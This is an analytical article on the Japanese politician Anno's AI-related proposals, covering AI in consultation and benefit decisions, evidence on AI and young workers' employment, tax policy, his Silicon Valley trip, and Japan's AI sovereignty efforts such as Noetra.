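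The checks also don't affect what AI does with the opinions. If 299 supporters praise a bill and one person points out that blind people can't use the form it requires, a summary of the main themes may omit the most useful comment. An AI interviewer can also influence answers by how it asks questions. People would need to be able to compare the summary with the original opinions, and a human reader would need to look specifically for rare objections.

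Anno's plan also poses a privacy risk because it would bring My Number, which exists for matters such as tax and social security, into politics. In principle, a platform can confirm that someone is a real person without storing the number, but it still needs a lasting code to recognise the same person next time. If that code can be traced to a name, a political party will hold a list of verified people and their opinions on bills. A leak could be serious for a civil servant who criticised a ministry, and the risk would keep some people silent. Anno did not tell HuffPost Korea what data the platform would keep or who would carry out the check. An independent body could verify identities and pass the party only an anonymous code.

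### Decisions about people

Anno wants some public money to reach people automatically. In the HuffPost Korea interview, he proposed a payment to people who need it, based on their income, as an alternative to cutting the consumption tax. He did not say what part AI would play. The party has similar plans for administration. It wants taxes and benefits to change gradually with income and to follow prices and wages, and it wants the state to tell people about help they may be entitled to.

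A computer can calculate benefit payments with a fixed formula. If the law sets a payment for each level of income, anyone can check the calculation, and errors usually come from wrong data. But if an AI system judges whether a claimant is telling the truth or which family a social worker should visit, the person affected may be unable to find out why it reached its conclusion. The manifesto's chapter on administration contains nothing about AI making such judgements.

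The human checks that Anno and his party have proposed don't settle the question either. The manifesto reserves "final political decisions" for humans, which covers laws and policies but does not clearly cover a ruling on one person's benefit. Under the party's plan for automatic tax returns, taxpayers consent before the system files anything and are notified before it takes money from their account. That protects people who can spot a mistake in their own figures. The party does not explain what happens when a taxpayer disputes the system's result, or whether an official would then have to review the case.

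## Jobs, incomes and Japan's place in the AI industry

In the July 2026 television interview in which he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, Anno said he expects so much from AI because "we have become able to procure thinking intelligence cheaply," according to News On Japan. He thinks this process has only just begun.

Cheap reasoning benefits its buyers but hurts some of the people who sell it. For example, a small company can afford legal or technical help it used to go without, while a graduate who might have provided that help can't find a job. Anno's comparison describes the size of the change, but not who will gain or lose from it.

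### The question about young workers

Anno's first question to the upper house's special committee on 8 July 2026 was about "AI unemployment", which here covers both lost jobs and lost openings for new workers. J-CAST News quoted him as saying there were signs abroad that AI was replacing intellectual work, and that new graduates seemed to be the most affected. He cited a 2025 Stanford University study that put customer service and software development among the most exposed occupations. He said employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in such jobs had fallen by about 16% relative to other jobs in the three years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

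He added that many of the Japanese students he talks to are worried, especially those studying computing. They use a slang verb, *gyurareru*, which means roughly "to get singularitied". It comes from the Japanese pronunciation of "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence.

Anno then asked the labour ministry which surveys it uses to track AI's effect on employment, in how much detail and over what period. If these were inadequate, he wanted continuous monitoring of the occupations most exposed to AI, so that the government could respond in time with retraining and help for people changing jobs. The ministry replied that there had been no large effect so far, including among young people.

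The 16% is a relative figure, so it does not show how many jobs disappeared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposed jobs fall from 100 to 89 while other jobs rise from 100 to 106. Exposed jobs have fallen by 11%, but the relative fall is 16% because 89 is 16% less than 106. The relative fall would also be 16% if exposed jobs stayed at 100 and other jobs grew to 119, even though no jobs would have been lost overall. Anno did say "relatively", but a listener who remembers only the number may think that one young worker in six was dismissed.

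Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen updated the study in August 2026 with payroll records covering millions of American workers. The gap had grown from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. It came mainly from companies hiring fewer beginners, not from layoffs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the team found no widespread job displacement.

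The team does not claim to have proved what caused the pattern. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began to open before generative AI was widely used. Some national surveys also show a smaller gap. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody knows how much. The update strengthens Anno's case for watching the figures closely, but it does not show that unemployment caused by AI is already common.

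### Evidence from Japan

The ministry's reply fits the published evidence. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* finds no clear sign that AI is significantly reducing the number of jobs in Japan. Job losses may be less common there than elsewhere because companies tend to keep employees for a long time and workers are scarce. Japan had about 75 million people aged 15 to 64 in 2020 and is officially projected to have 62 million in 2040.

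The labour ministry's annual white paper, published on 29 September 2026, focuses on AI and the labour market. The number of people in work reached a record high in 2025 and unemployment was roughly flat, according to *令和8年版「労働経済の分析」（労働経済白書）を読む*, a personnel consultant's summary (野石, 2026). The ministry accepts that AI may affect some occupations more than others, and recommends support for retraining and for workers who want to change jobs.

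These figures don't rule out the problem Anno raised. Long-term employment protects people who already have jobs, but it doesn't oblige a company to hire as many graduates next spring as last spring. A company reluctant to dismiss anyone may even cut graduate hiring more sharply. Total employment could keep rising, as more women and older people take jobs, while young people find it harder to start a career.

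The economy ministry has published a more alarming projection for 2040. It expects a surplus of 4.37 million office workers and 760,000 humanities and social science graduates, alongside a shortage of 1.24 million science graduates and 910,000 people from industrial high schools. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, objects that the projection assumes high economic growth and simply compares AI's abilities with those each job requires. The objection is fair, because an employer may keep a clerk whose tasks a machine could in principle do. But even if the surplus is half as large, retraining will be difficult, because a redundant office worker can't become an engineer after a short course.

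### Is monitoring enough?

Japan's regular labour forecasts are too infrequent for Anno's purpose, given that the American gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months. A government research institute projects labour supply and demand at the labour ministry's request, but in recent years only about once every five years, according to a ministry briefing of June 2026.

Unemployment figures come out much more often, but they may not show that a company now hires three graduates instead of five. To detect this, the government would need to count new hires frequently by age and occupation, and compare occupations exposed to AI with others. Anno's request for monitoring focused on exposed occupations is close to this.

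Better statistics are useful only if somebody acts on them. Anno did not say how large a fall should trigger a response, or how much retraining the government should then pay for. It would be sensible to settle both in advance, because the American evidence is still ambiguous after more than three years and a ministry could use that ambiguity to keep postponing a decision.

Some measures, such as training workers to use AI, are worth taking without waiting for proof of job losses. In finance and insurance, only 26.9% of Japanese workers who use AI have had training in it from their employer, compared with 54.8% in Germany, 57.2% in Britain and 60.5% in the United States, according to the white paper figures that 野石 reports. Manufacturing has a similar gap. AI users who had both received employer training and taught themselves were 37 percentage points more likely to say their performance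 had improved than those who had done neither. Keener workers may be more likely to seek training, so the training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but providing it is a low-risk policy.

Company training does not help people who have not been hired. Huxiu argues that AI now does the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets through which beginners used to develop judgement. If so, young people will need paid trainee posts more than courses, and the state may have to subsidise those posts. Anno did not propose this in his question.

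### Consumption tax, premiums and payments

Anno opposes cutting the consumption tax, Japan's value-added tax. In the July interview he called on Prime Minister Takaichi to change course. He acknowledged that keeping an election pledge is one way to take responsibility, but said she also has a duty to put people's livelihoods first.

He told HuffPost Korea in August that he opposed cutting the tax because it is a main source of money for social security, so a cut would pass the cost to future generations. He also argued that a cut would be an inefficient way to help with rising prices, because people with high incomes spend more and would save more from it. Raising the rate again would also be politically very hard, he said. His alternative is the automatic payment based on income.

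A two-point cut in consumption tax would save a hypothetical household with 2 million yen of taxable purchases a year about 40,000 yen, and one with 6 million yen about 120,000. If the government instead spent the same 160,000 yen entirely on the poorer household, it could give that household four times as much help. Supporters of a tax cut can reply that poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so 40,000 yen may matter more to the poorer household than 120,000 does to the richer one. A tax cut also reaches everyone when they buy things, whereas a payment can miss people whose income records are wrong or out of date. Anno's plan is the better use of limited money if the state can deliver the payments reliably.

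His other proposal is to lower social insurance premiums, which workers pay towards pensions and health care. He said young people complain that their take-home pay doesn't grow however hard they work, mainly because of these premiums, and that the burden falls too heavily on people of working age.

It would also take money away from social security, which is Anno's own objection to cutting the consumption tax. To avoid passing on the cost, the government would have to reduce benefits, raise another tax or rely on economic growth. Anno did not tell HuffPost Korea which he would choose. Reducing benefits is politically dangerous, as he learned from the 2025 row over asthma medication.

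Anno proposed the payments as a response to rising prices. In the interview, he did not link the payments or lower premiums to unemployment caused by AI, so they are not evidence of a plan to support workers whom AI displaces.

### Investment and productivity

Anno's longer-term answer to rising prices is to raise productivity by investing in AI, robots and self-driving vehicles. He did not specify an amount in the HuffPost Korea interview.

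The argument is sound over a decade, but households would see little relief from rising prices in the short term. A company has to buy a robot, install it and reorganise work around it before output rises, and in the meantime the spending adds to demand. Some price rises also have causes that Japanese factories can't remove, such as a weak yen that makes imported fuel more expensive.

Robots and self-driving vehicles suit Japan's shortage of workers, because a driverless bus in a town that can't find drivers replaces nobody. Office AI is riskier for employment if the economy ministry is right about a surplus of clerical staff. The same investment programme could relieve a shortage in one occupation and reduce openings in another, which is a reason to consider Anno's industrial policy and his question about young workers together.

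Japan's experience with information technology suggests that investing in equipment alone is not enough. From 1995 to 2004, Japanese investment in IT grew by an average of 3.5% a year, compared with 16.4% in the United States, and investment in workers' skills grew by only 0.2%, compared with 1.1%. The Japanese economy grew by 1.0% a year and the American economy by 3.4%. These figures come from the labour white paper, in which the ministry also compared 30 countries and found that those investing more in people seemed to get more growth from the same IT spending. The ministry cautions that this doesn't establish cause and effect. Japan was also recovering from a banking and property crash.

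Still, the comparison supports both Anno's call for investment and the ministry's view that companies should spend on AI and people together. By 2021, Japanese investment in skills had fallen to 58% of its 1995 level while company profits had more than tripled, so many companies could evidently have afforded more training. Anno has asked the government to prepare for retraining, but the industries he named to HuffPost Korea would need it from the start for the people who will operate and repair the machines.

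### What Anno heard in Silicon Valley

In August 2026 Anno visited Silicon Valley and interviewed people working at the forefront of AI development. He described the trip in a September post on note, a Japanese blogging site. The post's title begins with a quotation, 「AI研究者としての自分の賞味期限はあと１年」 ("my shelf life as an AI researcher is one more year"). It then refers to the final stages of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

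The business blogger Daisuke Imaizumi (今泉大輔) used Google's Gemini model to write a commentary on the post, and published the result. The commentary mixes what Anno reported with Gemini's own inferences, so it is much weaker evidence of Anno's views than the post itself. According to the commentary, the quotation refers to AI taking over AI research. AI systems already help to write the code and improve the training of their successors, and if they come to do most of that work, progress could accelerate beyond the pace that human researchers set.

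Leaders of some AI companies have called for slower development, but according to the commentary, researchers told Anno that there was no "slowdown button". Any company or country that stopped would expect a rival to overtake it. Gemini infers that governments should focus on defence and adaptation and expect little from rules meant to halt development. This resembles Anno's emphasis on cyber defence, but the commentary doesn't show that he drew the same conclusion about regulation.

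Gemini also discusses Andon Market, a shop with an AI manager. The AI recruited staff and negotiated their hourly pay while the shop was losing a lot of money. An AI can therefore manage employees even if it runs a business badly, and disputes about pay or unfair treatment may arise before such businesses are profitable.

According to the commentary, Anno recommends in his post that Japan send groups of people to the main overseas centres, because talented individuals who go alone lack a network for information and recruitment. About 1,000 people are said to lead the development of the most capable models, and the Chinese and Eastern European researchers among them have strong networks of this kind.

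In a second post, *トランプ大統領はなぜアンソロピックのアモディCEOやOpenAIのアルトマンCEOを叱っているのか？*, 今泉 (2026) adds that this "village" includes no Japanese people and nobody from the Matsuo laboratory, where Anno studied. It is unclear which of these claims come from Anno. The figure of 1,000 also sounds like an insider's impression, since the number depends on who counts as leading the work.

The people Anno met know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. They also work among colleagues who share their expectations, and their companies raise money on the promise of rapid progress. Their forecasts deserve serious attention, but a visitor who interviews people in only one place will hear fewer doubts than he would elsewhere.

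The forecast also makes the advice harder to follow. A Japanese team would need time to find jobs, win their colleagues' trust and learn from them. If human researchers have only a year left, most of the team would arrive too late to do much research. They could still tell Japan what is coming and help it obtain new systems, and the plan makes more sense if that is its purpose.

### Building models or securing access

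AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide for itself how it obtains, uses and controls AI. For the Japanese government, this means keeping control over decisions, and it wants to develop and deploy AI with allies and developing countries so that Japan depends less on the United States and China, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The LDP's white paper of May 2026 takes a similar position. News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* describes the party's aim as technological independence while staying connected to innovation abroad. Neither version requires Japan to make everything itself. Anno is not known to have defined the term.

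The government is nevertheless funding a large domestic project. Noetra, a company launched in July 2026, has 44 corporate investors, including SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The state has promised up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion) and plans to buy about 27,500 Nvidia chips for a computing centre in Sakai, near Osaka, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Noetra will focus on "physical AI", systems that control machines such as factory robots and vehicles. It hopes to use manufacturers' own data, which American and Chinese AI companies may find hard to get.

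Noetra's plans overlap with the industries that Anno wants Japan to invest in, but he has made no known statement about the company. It would be a small rival to the most capable general models, since the whole 1 trillion yen, spread over five years, is less than a tenth of American private investment in AI in 2023 alone. *繞著地球看AI-從AI消費國到AI生產國* (張, 2026) reports that the computing centre is due to open in June 2028. That is too late to catch up if the researchers Anno met are right about the next year or two. Otherwise, Noetra has more time, and good robots would be valuable in either case.

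Some people are more optimistic about what Japan can already build. In a July interview transcript on archive.tw (2026), one speaker said that Fugu Ultra 1.1, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, was slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 on many benchmarks. If independent tests confirm this, it weakens the argument that Japan must look abroad for its best AI. It also matters whether Fugu can run without foreign companies' models, because if it can't, it would stop working when a supplier withdrew.

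Domestic development doesn't remove foreign dependence either. 張 points out that Noetra's computing power comes entirely from Nvidia, an American company. If relations with Washington worsened, chips already in Sakai would keep running, whereas a model on an American company's servers could become unavailable within hours. But Japan would still need Nvidia for replacements and next-generation chips.

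Securing access to foreign models is cheaper and gives Japanese users better general systems now. Masaaki Taira, who heads the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters, told Toyo Keizai in November 2026 that the government can now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happens. These links are useful in an emergency, but they depend on American policy and the companies' willingness to cooperate. Anno's reported plan for Japanese teams overseas has the same weakness, because a contact at a laboratory may give early warning of a new model but can't promise that Japan will be allowed to use it.

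Japan would do better to buy access to the best general models for most purposes and build its own where it has unusual data or can't tolerate an interruption. A translation service can switch suppliers, but a hospital or power company needs a tested replacement that runs on computers in Japan. Contracts with several foreign developers would reduce the harm from losing access to one. Open-weight models offer further protection because no supplier can withdraw them, though they bring the risk of cyberattack that Anno warned about in October, as ITmedia reported.
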